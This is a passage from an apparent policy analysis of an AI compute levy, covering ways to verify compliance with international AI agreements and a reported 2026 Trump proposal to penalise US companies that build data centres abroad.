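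A later study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), describes six ways to check compliance, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that governments could eventually combine these to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. A levy that began in 2027 would have to rely mostly on company records and ordinary audits.

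### A penalty for building abroad

The fourth design doesn't require anyone to measure training. President Trump threatened a levy of this kind on 20 November 2026, a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". He was objecting to a project in Finland, apparently Google's €13 billion investment.

*Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump gave no details and that none of that day's White House releases set out a policy. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the tax would cover buildings that American companies only lease. This could decide whether the tax works, because if leases were exempt, a Finnish company could build the data centre and rent it to Google.

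The president also probably couldn't impose the tax himself. Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump didn't say whether he would ask Congress to act or rely on existing powers. He might be able to use export licences instead, since most large foreign sites need American chips. No detailed proposal seems to have followed by early December.

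Under the break-even rule, a penalty adds to the cost of moving. At a levy of 20%, the company in the example gained $3 billion by moving its cluster, so a penalty of more than $3 billion would keep it at home. Sweden's charge on money that investors moved abroad worked similarly, but it did not stop foreigners from trading in London. An American penalty likewise would not apply to foreign developers. It also would not apply to an American company that rented an existing foreign cluster for three months to train one model, unless the law covered rentals too.

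A penalty would also fall on data centres that have nothing to do with avoiding tax. As Axios's Ina Fried notes in Bragg's article, American companies often need sites abroad to keep services reliable, respond quickly to local users and obey laws on where they process data. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also argued two days after Trump spoke that putting all the infrastructure in the United States would leave it vulnerable. A penalty aimed only at relocated training would have to exempt data centres built for these reasons. Companies would then have a reason to describe training clusters as serving local customers, and the tax authority would again have to find out what the chips were doing.
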